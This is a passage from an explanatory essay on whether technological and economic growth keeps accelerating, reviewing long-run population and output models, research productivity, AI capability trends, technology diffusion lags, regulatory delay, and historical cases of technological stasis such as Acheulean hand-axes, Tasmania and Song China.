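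By 1500 the Old World had about 5 people per square kilometer, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Estimates for Tasmania are too uncertain to rank it against Australia.

This second test doesn't depend on guesses about growth in the Stone Age. Historians disagree widely about how many people lived in the Americas before Columbus, but even if Kremer's figure is four times too low, the Americas still come second. However, he had only five regions, and they differed in much besides size. The Old World also had most of the animals and many of the plants that people could domesticate. So the test supports a link between population and technology over very long periods, but it can't show that growth was hyperbolic, because that would require knowing how fast each region's technology improved and when.

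### Twelve thousand years of world output

The economist David Roodman thought output would be a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, he estimated the annual value of everything the world produced from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people at $400 each, and ends at $73.6 trillion, both in 1990 dollars.

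A single hyperbola also fits this series remarkably well. History is full of accidents such as the Black Death, so Roodman built a model in which growth tends to speed up with size but is also subject to random shocks. After fitting it to the data, he ran it 10,000 times from the starting point. The runs varied widely. In a smaller set of runs, output exploded before 3000 BCE in one and still hadn't by 5000 CE in others. When he ran the model forward from 2019, output became infinite by 2047 in half the runs, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

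Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the infinity avoidable, but in the fitted model the chance of never reaching it was negligible. He doesn't take this as a literal forecast. The model is continuous, with every improvement immediately spreading around the world and adding to the next. A simplified example shows what happens if this takes time. An economy starts with one unit of technology and one unit of everything else, and produces one unit a year. In the first generation it doubles both, so output rises fourfold. Four times the output allows four times the investment, so in the next generation both triple, and output rises ninefold. In the generation after that, output rises 49-fold. Output quickly becomes absurdly large, but it is still finite at the end of every generation.

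In another version, Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up. Output took off as before, then collapsed after the resources ran down. He concludes that the human economy is unstable, and treats explosion and collapse as two signs of this instability. This is close to the treadmill argument, although his equations don't include innovations needed to solve problems created by earlier ones.

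He also tested the model by fitting it only to data before a given date and checking how well it predicted the next figure. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated paths. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the growth before them. The four figures since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Growth jumped more in the nineteenth century than a smooth hyperbola predicts, and since 1990 it has been slower and steadier than predicted.

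### How good are the ancient numbers?

Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many of these studies use, wrote that "we haven’t just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." They had some evidence, since ancient Rome and China held censuses, but there is very little for earlier periods.

Estimates of world population don't reliably show whether growth sped up between the invention of farming and the Roman Empire. Published estimates range from about 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BCE, from 5 to 20 million for 5000 BCE and from 170 to 400 million for the year 1. If the true figures were 1, 20 and 170 million, growth slowed from 0.06 percent a year in the first five thousand years to 0.04 percent in the second. If they were 10, 10 and 400 million, the population didn't grow in the first period and grew 0.07 percent a year in the second.

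Using output instead of population doesn't help with this. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so estimates of ancient output are mostly population estimates multiplied by a nearly constant income per person. Roodman's series therefore doesn't independently confirm Kremer's.

We can safely conclude that growth was much faster in the last three centuries than in the previous ten thousand years, because the difference is far larger than any plausible error. But a single jump in the growth rate could explain that difference. The claim that growth rose steadily with size throughout the period depends on the least reliable numbers.

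### One curve or several steps?

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) described the same history as a series of steady states. He used estimates of world output over two million years, mainly from the economist Brad De Long. In his account, output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about every 1,000 years among farmers and about every 15 years in industrial societies. Growth was roughly exponential within each period and became much faster from one period to the next.

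From hunting to farming, the doubling time fell by a factor of about 250, and from farming to industry by a factor of nearly 70. Another change of that size would reduce it from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson said his data only weakly suggested such a change, which is fair, since the pattern consists of two transitions. He also chose how many periods to use, and enough exponentials can fit almost any rising curve.

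Still, step changes in growth explain Roodman's errors fairly well. If growth jumps to a new rate, a smooth curve fitted to the earlier data will at first be too low. If growth then stays at that rate, a curve fitted through the jump will later be too high, because it projects further acceleration. Roodman found the first error in the nineteenth century and the second after 1990. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel also argues that the old data are too poor to favor one smooth hyperbola over a few separate transitions.

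If growth follows the hyperbola, it should speed up again just because the economy is now larger. If it follows the steps, it should stay steady until something as important as farming or industry comes along, and we can't reliably predict when from the record. Advanced AI is the obvious candidate, but the reasons for thinking so come from the growth models, not from Hanson's two transitions.

### Has growth already peaked?

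The philosopher Magnus Vinding draws a third conclusion from the long record, that the era of rising growth rates may be over. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), he points out that economists generally predict a continuing decline in growth, and that innovation, scientific progress and the growth of supercomputers have all slowed.

The economic part of the case is that growth has slowed. The world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s but only about 3 percent a year in the 2010s, and it has doubled about three times since 1960. By De Long's estimates of earlier history, growth was always faster at the end of three doublings than at the start, as it was for the three between about 600 BCE and 1715, before the Industrial Revolution. A slowdown across three doublings is therefore new.

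Counting in doublings is the right way to test a hyperbola, because growth in a hyperbola depends on the size of the economy and not on the calendar. On that test, the recent record is clearly evidence against continuing acceleration. It is much less clear that the slowdown is unprecedented. The last three doublings took about 60 years, and the figures for ancient output are often centuries apart, so they wouldn't show a 60-year slowdown even if there had been many. Roodman similarly says that there have been other slowdowns, each of which ended in a burst of innovation.

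Slower population growth accounts for nearly half the decline in output growth. The population grew about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and a little over 1 percent a year in the 2010s. When fewer people join the workforce, total output grows more slowly even if technology improves as fast as before. But growth in output per person has also slowed, both worldwide and in the richest countries.

Vinding also argues that many technologies are near their physical limits. Electric motors already turn around 90 percent of the energy they receive into motion. But some processes are still far from their limits. When it is 10 degrees Celsius colder outside than inside, an ideal heat pump would deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, and real ones deliver about four. Crops store perhaps a thousandth of the sunlight that falls on a field. These examples show that improvements are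 still possible, though not that engineers will get close to the limits.

The slowdown is good evidence against smooth hyperbolic growth and is what one would expect late in one of Hanson's periods. An economy growing by 3 percent a year still doubles in about 23 years, so the slowdown isn't evidence of a standstill.

### The same progress from more researchers

Output can grow for reasons other than innovation, so a better test would compare technological progress with the effort that goes into it. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, did this for several industries and for the American economy as a whole. They calculated research productivity by dividing a technology's percentage growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so that equipment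 counts too and rising salaries don't look like rising effort.

Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. That is growth of about 35 percent a year. By 2014, maintaining this rate took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen to an eighteenth of its former level, halving about every ten years.

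For the whole economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more workers and machines don't explain. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by nearly half. Research productivity, the growth produced per unit of research effort, has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. It also declined in medical research and in research to raise crop yields.

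These findings fit the growth models in which φ is below 1, so that discoveries get harder as technology improves. They also suggest that researchers are on something like a treadmill of their own, since the chip industry had to double its research effort every ten years to keep chips improving at a constant percentage. But the intervals between innovations don't have to shrink, and nobody is forced to keep expanding research. If the industry had stopped adding researchers, chips would have kept improving, but more slowly.

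One reply is that the result depends on the unit of progress. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If progress is measured in transistors added per year instead of percentage growth, each researcher achieved roughly 160,000 times as much at the end of that period as at the beginning. Both calculations are valid, but percentages are the natural unit for economists because a constant percentage improvement keeps incomes growing at a constant rate. It is less obvious which unit matters for someone who has to keep up with new technology.

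Another objection, made by Alexey Guzey and several co-authors in an essay on the paper, is that total factor productivity measures ideas badly. This has some force, because recessions, bad laws and the mix of industries also change productivity. But it can't explain the result for chips, where the measure is physical. For chips, the doubt is about which spending counts as research on making transistors smaller. Bloom and colleagues tried narrower and broader definitions and found a large decline in research productivity each time.

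Research productivity may instead have fallen because the researchers changed. When a field grows 18-fold, it has to recruit people who are less gifted or less interested than the first researchers, so average productivity would fall even if discoveries were as easy as ever. In that case, very capable machines might restore some of the lost productivity, but if discoveries themselves are harder, machines would face the same difficulty as people. The data on spending and growth fit both explanations, and both imply that percentage growth would slow if the amount of human effort stayed constant.

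### Is AI progress still accelerating?

The best-documented recent speedup is in AI. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research group Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues also used, rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, up from 8 before, an increase of about 90 percent.

Since then the pace has hardly changed. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. A later Epoch estimate, for the period since September 2024, is 14 points a year. So far, then, the index has sped up once and then risen at a steady pace. But two and a half years is a short time, and a point on the index is not a fixed amount of invention. If each point makes an AI system a constant percentage more useful, a steady number of points a year means that usefulness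 grows by a constant percentage each year, not by a constant amount.

METR measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, that an AI system can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, this was three and a half minutes. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it was an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months after Sonnet.

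The length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In the January table, it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the recent values by up to 20 percent. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. The shorter doubling times are again clear evidence that progress got faster. There are no reliable measurements of the newest systems to show whether the doubling time is still shrinking. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, tested in spring 2026, is "at least 16 hours", but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

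A kitchen thermometer that stops at 100 degrees has the same problem. It reads 100 in both boiling water and an oven at 250. If METR's chart flattened at 16 hours, that would reflect the limits of the tasks, not of AI. Extending the curve upward at the old rate would be a guess.

AI developers have published figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, though Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still had to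 step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

These are shares of the work, not measurements of speed, since the tasks people still do can delay the rest. The companies also have an interest in appearing far ahead, and outsiders can't check most of the figures.

The best score on the index kept rising by about the same number of points a year while AI's share of the developers' work rose steeply. If AI had already made research several times faster, we would expect the score to have risen faster too, unless the remaining improvements were getting harder at about the same rate. That could have happened, since Bloom and colleagues found this pattern for chips. The steady rise is therefore weak evidence against a large speed-up so far, and we can infer little from it about what would happen if AI took over the work that people still do.

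### People, output and inventions

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) compare several kinds of record in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*. World population and world output have both followed hyperbolas over roughly the last thousand years. Each time the time left until the supposed singularity halves, population doubles and output quadruples.

They also examined lists of great events, such as the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion and the rise of democracy. On one list, the interval between events shrinks so regularly that the curve fitted to their frequency reaches infinity in 2029. The curve gives about one event every 490 years in 1029, one every four or five years in 2020 and one every year and a half in 2026. This pattern looks exactly like the treadmill, but it depends on who writes the list. People know more about recent history and find more of it important, so a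 list compiled from memory would show shrinking intervals even if great events were equally common in every age.

American patents give a different result. Bellina and colleagues find that the number of patents grew exponentially, quickly until about 1860 and more slowly afterward. Growth can look steeper over a shorter stretch of the same record, to which Solé and colleagues fitted a hyperbola. The number of technology codes, the patent office's categories for inventions, grew only linearly until 1980. New kinds of invention therefore appeared at a steady pace while the number of inventions grew exponentially, which is possible because inventors keep recombining existing technologies.

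| Record | What it measures | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| World population | People | Accelerated until the 1960s, then slowed |
| World output | Output | Accelerated over the long run; slower since the 1960s |
| Output per person in the leading economies | Output | Roughly steady growth since about 1900 |
| Transistors per chip, to 2014 | Invention in one field | Steady growth, with ever more researchers |
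| American patents | Inventions, and the rules for patenting them | Roughly steady growth, at different rates in different periods |
| Patent technology codes, to 1980 | New kinds of invention | Steady pace |
| Epoch's index | Ability of AI systems | Sped up in 2024, steady since |
| METR's task lengths | Ability of AI systems | Faster since 2024; unreliable above 16 hours |

None of these records shows a standstill. The strongest evidence of continuing acceleration comes from population and output, but these measure innovation only indirectly, and how well they do so has changed over time. While people lived near subsistence, a better plow or a new crop eventually meant more people, so population was a fair indicator of technology. Once richer people began to have smaller families, an invention could completely change daily life without affecting population. Output also misses some of the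 value of innovation because it counts what people pay for, so a vaccine that ends a disease but costs a few dollars may add less to output than a new model of car.

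## How fast people, firms and institutions absorb technology

Whether the adaptation gap grows depends on how quickly people respond to innovation as well as on the pace of innovation. To "absorb" a technology can mean at least four different things:

- First adoption: people in a country start using the technology. Researchers measure this as an adoption lag, the number of years between invention and arrival.
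- Widespread use: most of the people who could benefit from it use it, and use it a lot. The usual measures are the share of possible users who have it and the amount of use per person.
- Productive reorganization: firms rearrange their work to take advantage of it. Economists look for more output from the same labor and equipment.
- Legal and social adjustment: laws, habits and institutions change to deal with its effects. The measure is usually a delay, counted either from the technology's arrival or from the first sign of harm.

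A country can be quick to introduce a technology but slow to adapt to it. New York had a generating station within about two years of the first practical light bulbs, but American factories took about forty years to reorganize around electric power.

### Technologies arrive sooner than they used to

The best long-run evidence is about when countries first adopt a technology. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. In a 2008 draft of the paper, where the average was 47 years, they report that a technology invented ten years after another typically had a lag 4.3 years shorter. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it didn't begin with computers or postwar trade.

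Comin and Hobijn had to infer most arrival dates from how use grew afterward. Use normally rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so a country whose steam fleet is still growing steeply probably got steamships recently. This method dates the arrival of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Japan had steamships well before 1901, so the dates are more useful for comparing countries than for knowing when a technology arrived. Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of their estimates because these put a country's adoption of a technology more than ten years before its invention.

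*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the method to 25 technologies and found an average lag of 42 years. The average for individual technologies ranged from 130 years for mechanized spindles, invented in 1779, to 6 years for the internet, which the paper dates to 1983. The table shows the typical lags, in years, implied by the paper's fitted trends. Its Western group includes Japan.

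| Year of invention | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 | 79 |
| 1900 | 20 | 34 |
| 1980 | 11 | 14 |

Adoption lags shortened everywhere, and most where they had been longest. Between 1900 and 1980 the Western lag fell by almost half, while output per person in the leading economies grew at a roughly steady rate. If that growth rate is a fair guide to the pace of innovation, the part of the adaptation gap caused by waiting for technologies to arrive also fell by almost half.

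Some of the decline may be an illusion, but not all of it can be. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, so the longest lag they could have found was 20 years for a technology invented in 1983 and more than 180 for one invented in 1820. Countries that will adopt a recent technology very late are missing from the average because they haven't adopted it yet. However, Comin and Mestieri date harvesters to 1912, so a lag of around ninety years could have appeared in the data, and the average was only 36.

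The lags also depend on when the count starts. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, added mobile networks and green energy to the list. The average lag across its 31 technologies is 41 years, but the lag is only 7 years for 3G networks and 2 years for 4G. The paper counts 3G from its public launch in Japan and 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, but solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973. Counting from the launch leaves out the years a technology spends in the laboratory, which makes the mobile networks look faster than they were.

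Technologies of the same age can take very different amounts of time to reach a country. Kidney transplants and solar cells both date from 1954 in these data, but transplants took 14 years to arrive in the average country and solar power took 56. Among technologies dated to 1973, cellphones and personal computers took 14 years on average and electric cars took 37. Solar panels and electric cars were much more expensive than the alternatives for decades, and drivers also needed somewhere to charge. If the next important technologies are more like solar power than like 4G, the average lag could rise again.

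A society can greatly increase the speed at which it adopts new technologies. According to Comin and Hobijn, Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but adopted those invented since 1950 about as fast as the rich countries. This is strong evidence that how quickly a society first adopts technologies isn't fixed, but weaker evidence about countries at the technological frontier, because those four could copy technologies that others had already tested.

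### Arrival is not use

A country may have adopted the telephone even if its only exchange is in the capital and hardly anyone can make a call. Comin and Mestieri therefore also estimated how intensively each country uses a technology in the long run, after allowing for the size of its economy. Countries outside the West reach about 47 percent of the Western level. Their use relative to the West is about 5 percent lower for each decade later that a technology was invented.

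Poorer countries now get new technologies almost as early as rich ones but don't use them nearly as much. The average Western income rose from 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, and Comin and Mestieri attribute three quarters of that increase to differences in how technologies spread.

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an older study by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by 4 percent a year, which would halve the differences in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. This result is compatible with the newer one. Differences are huge when a technology is new and some countries have none of it, so they can shrink quickly and still leave a large gap that never closes.

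Fink and colleagues report better figures for the newest technologies. They put developing economies at 135 percent of the advanced level for 4G and 98 percent for 3G, and describe this as leapfrogging. But for mobile networks they count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, including people who can't afford a phone. They mostly measure technologies invented before 1990 by actual use. Among these, like Comin and Mestieri, they find larger gaps for newer inventions, though the trend is weaker.

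### Forty years to rebuild the factory

Firms can buy a technology long before they learn to use it well. Electric light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. But in 1899, according to David (1990), electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting. Both figures took roughly another two decades to reach 50 percent. Damron reports in *Gains from factory electrification* that electricity's share of manufacturing power rose from 10 percent in 1900, slightly above David's starting figure, to 80 percent in 1930.

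Much of the delay came from the design of factory buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Machines had to stand close to the engine, so owners stacked them on several floors, and all the belts ran at the same speed. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts gained fairly little.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, a change that *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) places between 1880 and 1930. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter factories with fewer floors, and do without most of the shafts and belts. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links these factories to markedly faster growth in manufacturing productivity after the First World War, about forty years after the first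 power stations.

In Damron's data on individual manufacturers in North Carolina, those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that didn't. Better-run firms may have electrified sooner, which would exaggerate the effect, but this comparison is still more convincing evidence that electrification raised productivity than two national trends that coincided.

Reorganization may be slow even when everybody knows what to do. If factory buildings last forty years and owners replace them only when they wear out, replacing half of them takes twenty years, however good the new design is. Faster invention doesn't make buildings wear out sooner, although competition can lead owners to tear them down early. Skills may also change slowly if workers learn most of their trade when young.

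David wrote about electricity to explain why computers had not yet done much for measured productivity. American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s. That was about 24 years after the first commercial microprocessor, which would mean firms reorganized much faster than they did for electricity, but about 44 years after the first commercial computers, which would mean they were no faster. With two cases and an arbitrary starting date, we can't tell whether firms have become quicker at reorganizing.

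### More code, but not much more software

AI has spread quickly among programmers. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions in more than 30 million code contributions by about 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, and finds that other countries are catching up. AI increased developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 percent.

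Direct measurements like this one don't depend on the wording of a question, as surveys of firms do. A survey that asks whether a firm uses AI to produce its goods or services will give a lower figure than one that asks whether it uses AI for anything, so a change of wording can look like a jump in adoption. Neither question distinguishes a firm that has reorganized around AI from one where an employee occasionally uses it to draft an email.

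Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on when those developers used AI tools. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding agents that work interactively with the programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent. The gains shrank at each later stage between writing code and shipping it.

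| Stage | Change with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Coding activity | +180% |
| Number of projects | +50% |
| Software releases | +30% |
| New apps in four app marketplaces | Moderate increase |
| Total use of apps in those marketplaces | No increase |

Quartz (2026) reports an even larger contrast for the latest tools, with 741 percent more lines of code but only 20 percent more releases. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, though, since a programmer can write the same program in a hundred lines or a thousand.

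Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at only 0.25. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, if coding and all other work are equally important, 180 percent more coding raises output by 24 percent, and unlimited coding would raise it by only 26 percent. If people also did the other work twice as fast, output would more than double.

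A bottleneck before release slows innovation itself, because unfinished code is not yet an innovation anyone has to adapt to. AI developers write software too, so the same bottleneck probably slows some AI research. But it limits the production of technology, and would remain even if society could absorb new software instantly.

The last two rows of the table are more relevant to the equilibrium reply. Total app use was flat, as we would expect if absorption had a ceiling, because people have only so many hours to spend on apps. (They may still benefit by switching to better ones.) Yet developers released more apps, when they should have released fewer if weak demand slowed innovation. One likely reason is that AI also made apps cheaper to produce, so an app can pay for itself with a smaller audience. Falling costs can therefore offset the slowdown that falling demand is supposed to cause.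 The tools are very new, though, and developers may lose interest if they keep releasing apps that nobody uses.

### Laws and the pacing problem

Legal scholars call the law's lag behind technology the "pacing problem". Gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) show how long this lag can be. Companies began selling them for refrigerators around 1930 and later used them in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. The agreement came about 57 years after sales began and 13 years after the warning.

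In his essay for The Roots of Progress, Crawford uses the ozone layer as an example of good detection because scientists forecast the damage before it caused widespread harm. That is fair, but the warning still came long after CFCs were introduced. Doctors described the jaw disease caused by white phosphorus matches in the 1840s, within about twenty years of the first matches, but governments then took more than sixty years to ban white phosphorus widely. The danger from CFCs took longer to find, though governments responded far more quickly once they knew about it. A rotting jaw is much easier to notice than a chemical reaction in the upper atmosphere. If new technologies cause subtler harms, better science may do no more than keep detection times from growing.

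Two cases can't establish a trend, and a list of completed regulatory delays is biased in the same way as the adoption lags, because it omits recent technologies that regulators will take sixty years to control. No data on laws are as systematic as Comin and Hobijn's data on adoption, and any attempt to collect them would face the old objection that cultural lag is subjective.

Slow regulation doesn't always widen the gap. When a technology needs permission first, as a new drug does, a slow regulator delays the technology along with the rules for using it. A new app usually needs no permission, so a slow regulator doesn't delay it. Societies can also choose to hold a technology back.

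### Future shock or faster adaptation

The writer Alvin Toffler thought people themselves would limit how fast technology could be absorbed. In a 1965 essay he defined future shock as "the dizzying disorientation brought on by the premature arrival of the future", and predicted that people would become steadily less able to deal rationally with their surroundings. He cited violence and irrationality in the world around him as early symptoms, but these have many other possible causes, and he had no measurements linking them to the pace of change.

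In his work on social acceleration, the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa describes a "contraction of the present", in which people can rely on their expectations for shorter and shorter periods. People and institutions then have to keep speeding up just to stay where they are. Rosa calls the result a frenetic standstill, in which people feel constantly rushed but don't feel they are getting anywhere, and he links it to burnout and alienation.

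Crawford thinks that societies have become better at adapting, and he gives other examples besides industrial poisons. The printing press contributed to more than a century of religious wars in Europe, while the internet has so far caused nothing comparable. When blight destroyed the Irish potato crop in the 1840s, about a million people died and another million emigrated, together a quarter of the population. He doubts that any modern event has done the same to a developed country. He also thinks the world was far better able to respond to Covid in 2020 than to influenza in 1918.

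The examples are suggestive, but blight and influenza are natural disasters. They show that wealth, science and transport help people survive shocks, which is a different ability from adjusting to a stream of new technology. Crawford asks for counterexamples, and industrial warfare is an obvious one. The First World War involved some of the richest and best-educated societies that had ever existed, yet armies spent about four years learning to fight with and against machine guns and heavy artillery, and millions died in the meantime.

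The adoption data count against Toffler if he meant that people would become unable to take up new technology, since they have been taking it up faster and faster for two centuries. The data don't count against Rosa, who would expect people to adopt things faster because they feel they have to. Crawford's view that people have become better at adapting and Rosa's that they spend more of their lives doing it can both be true. Suppose a worker needs two years to master each new system and gets a new one every ten years, so she spends a fifth of her career learning. If she learns twice as fast but a new system arrives every two and a half years, she spends two fifths of her career learning.

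We would need to know how much time people have spent adapting over several generations, and how much distress it has caused them, to settle the matter. Nobody surveyed workers about this in 1850, so a direct comparison with the early industrial period is impossible. Recent complaints about stress can't replace that comparison, because people in earlier periods may have complained just as much.

The age of the population may also start to matter more. People who grow up with a technology usually find it easier to use than people who first encounter it at sixty, so part of a society's adaptation happens as one generation replaces another. With fewer births and longer lives, this replacement slows. Toffler wrote that man's capacity to adapt may have limits, "but they have yet to be defined". Crawford says only that a growing inability to adapt would reverse the historical trend.

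### Which kinds of adaptation are speeding up

First adoption has clearly sped up, and by enough to outweigh the problems with the data. The trend must end, because a lag can't fall below zero. The internet's lag was six years, so if lags kept shrinking by 4.3 years for each decade later a technology is invented, a technology invented 14 years after the internet would have no lag.

Countries now catch up with one another in using new technologies faster than they did before 1925, but use in poorer countries still levels off far below use in the leading ones. Firms seem to take about as long to reorganize around a new technology as they used to, with a delay of decades for both electricity and computers, although the starting date for computers is debatable. It is unknown whether laws and customs now adapt faster or slower. A few cases suggest that governments now act faster once they recognize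 a harm, but not that they recognize it sooner.

There is little direct evidence of a hard limit on how fast people, firms or institutions can absorb technology, apart from the number of hours in a day. But faster adoption can lengthen the time people live with a technology before the law addresses it. Suppose a law always arrives 50 years after an invention. If the technology takes 37 years to reach a country, as was typical in the West for inventions of 1820, people there live with it for 13 years before the law arrives. If it takes 11 years, they live with it for 39.

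## Societies that stood still, lost technology or held it back

If technology can settle into a steady state, it may have done so before. Archaeologists and historians know of a tool that barely changed for more than a million years, of skills that disappeared, and of people who deliberately held a technology back. These cases can help us work out what kept technology stable and what ended that stability. We can't use them to estimate how often societies settle, because there are few of them and people remember them for how they turned out.

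### A design that lasted 1.5 million years

Early humans began making Acheulean hand-axes, which are large, often teardrop-shaped stone cutting tools, around 1.8 million years ago, according to *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication*. For roughly the next 1.5 million years, more than a hundred times as long as people have farmed, the design varied little across two continents and almost every habitat these humans occupied.

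Something must have kept correcting the design, because nobody copies an object perfectly. Suppose each maker copied the previous hand-axe with a random error of about 3 percent in size. Many of the errors would cancel, but the total error would still grow with the square root of the number of copies, reaching about 30 percent after 100 copies. After 60,000 copies, one for each generation in 1.5 million years, a typical hand-axe would be more than a thousand times too large or too small.

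*An Experimental Test of the Accumulated Copying Error Model of Cultural Mutation* measured copying errors by having 200 people copy the size of a hand-axe on a screen, each working from the previous person's copy. Real hand-axes varied less than these errors predict. The paper suggests three possible reasons: makers kept to sizes that fitted the hand, sizes drifted in a way that happened to limit variation, or each maker discovered a good size by using the tool. The first and third would be negative feedbacks, since someone with an awkward hand-axe has a reason to make the next one differently.

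The main dispute is whether the hand-axe's design was cultural. Most archaeologists assume that people learned it from one another, but *The acheulean handaxe* argues that this assumption dates from the early nineteenth century and that nobody has properly tested it. The paper compares hand-axes to birdsong and suggests that genes partly controlled their form. If so, hand-axes provide little evidence about whether learned technology reaches an equilibrium.

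The evidence that hand-axes changed little is good, because archaeologists have thousands of them. But wood and hide rarely survive, so tools made from them may have changed without leaving a trace. From about 300,000 years ago, toolmakers in many regions turned to flakes struck from carefully prepared stones, and hand-axes gradually became rare.

### Skills that disappeared in Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly 12,000 years ago. The archaeologist Rhys Jones found that by around 3,500 years ago, Tasmanians had stopped making bone tools and mostly stopped eating fish. European visitors in the eighteenth century described one of the simplest toolkits on record.

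In a 2004 paper, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained this by the island's small population. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most learners do worse than that expert, but a few do better through luck or ingenuity, and a larger group is likely to include a better best learner. Average skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

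where N is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, and β measures how much learners vary. Skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577).

In Henrich's model, it takes about 620 people to keep a fairly easy skill (α/β = 7) and about 4,550 to keep a harder one (α/β = 9). An isolated population of 4,000, a common estimate for Tasmania, would keep the easy skill and gradually lose the hard one without anyone choosing to give it up. The loss would stop once people were left with a simpler version that was easier to copy. Kremer argued that more people produce more ideas, and in Henrich's model population size also affects whether people keep the ideas they already have.

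The anthropologist Dwight Read replied that Tasmanian tools may simply have suited Tasmania, and that the environment explains the complexity of hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population size does. Krist Vaesen and colleagues added in 2016 that, unlike people in the model, hunter-gatherers don't generally learn from the most skilled person in the whole population. But Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that larger Pacific island societies had more kinds of fishing tools, though they compared only ten societies.

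Henrich's model shows convincingly that isolation can cause a loss of skill, but the evidence that it did so in Tasmania is weak. The dates come from only a few sites. British colonists arrived in 1803 and ended any equilibrium there was, and many of the written descriptions come from the period when they were killing and displacing the people they described.

### Song China and the equilibrium trap

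Under the Song dynasty, from 960 to 1279, Chinese printers invented movable type, soldiers used gunpowder weapons and sailors began to steer by compass. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that iron production reached about 125,000 tons in 1078, roughly six times its level in 806. On the usual account, major inventions became rarer over the next few centuries.

Conquest is one explanation. Jurchen armies took the north, including much of the iron industry, in 1127, and the Mongols had conquered the rest by 1279. In 1973 the historian Mark Elvin proposed another explanation, the "high-level equilibrium trap". He argued that Chinese farming and trade were efficient enough to support a growing population without new machines. Labor became cheap while land, wood and metal became expensive, so labor-saving machines were no longer worth buying.

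Suppose a machine costs 30 silver coins a year and replaces two workers. If each worker earns 20 coins a year, the machine saves 10. If wages fall to 10 coins, it loses 10, so nobody buys it. This resembles the brake in the equilibrium reply, except that demand is weak because labor is cheap, not because people have trouble adapting.

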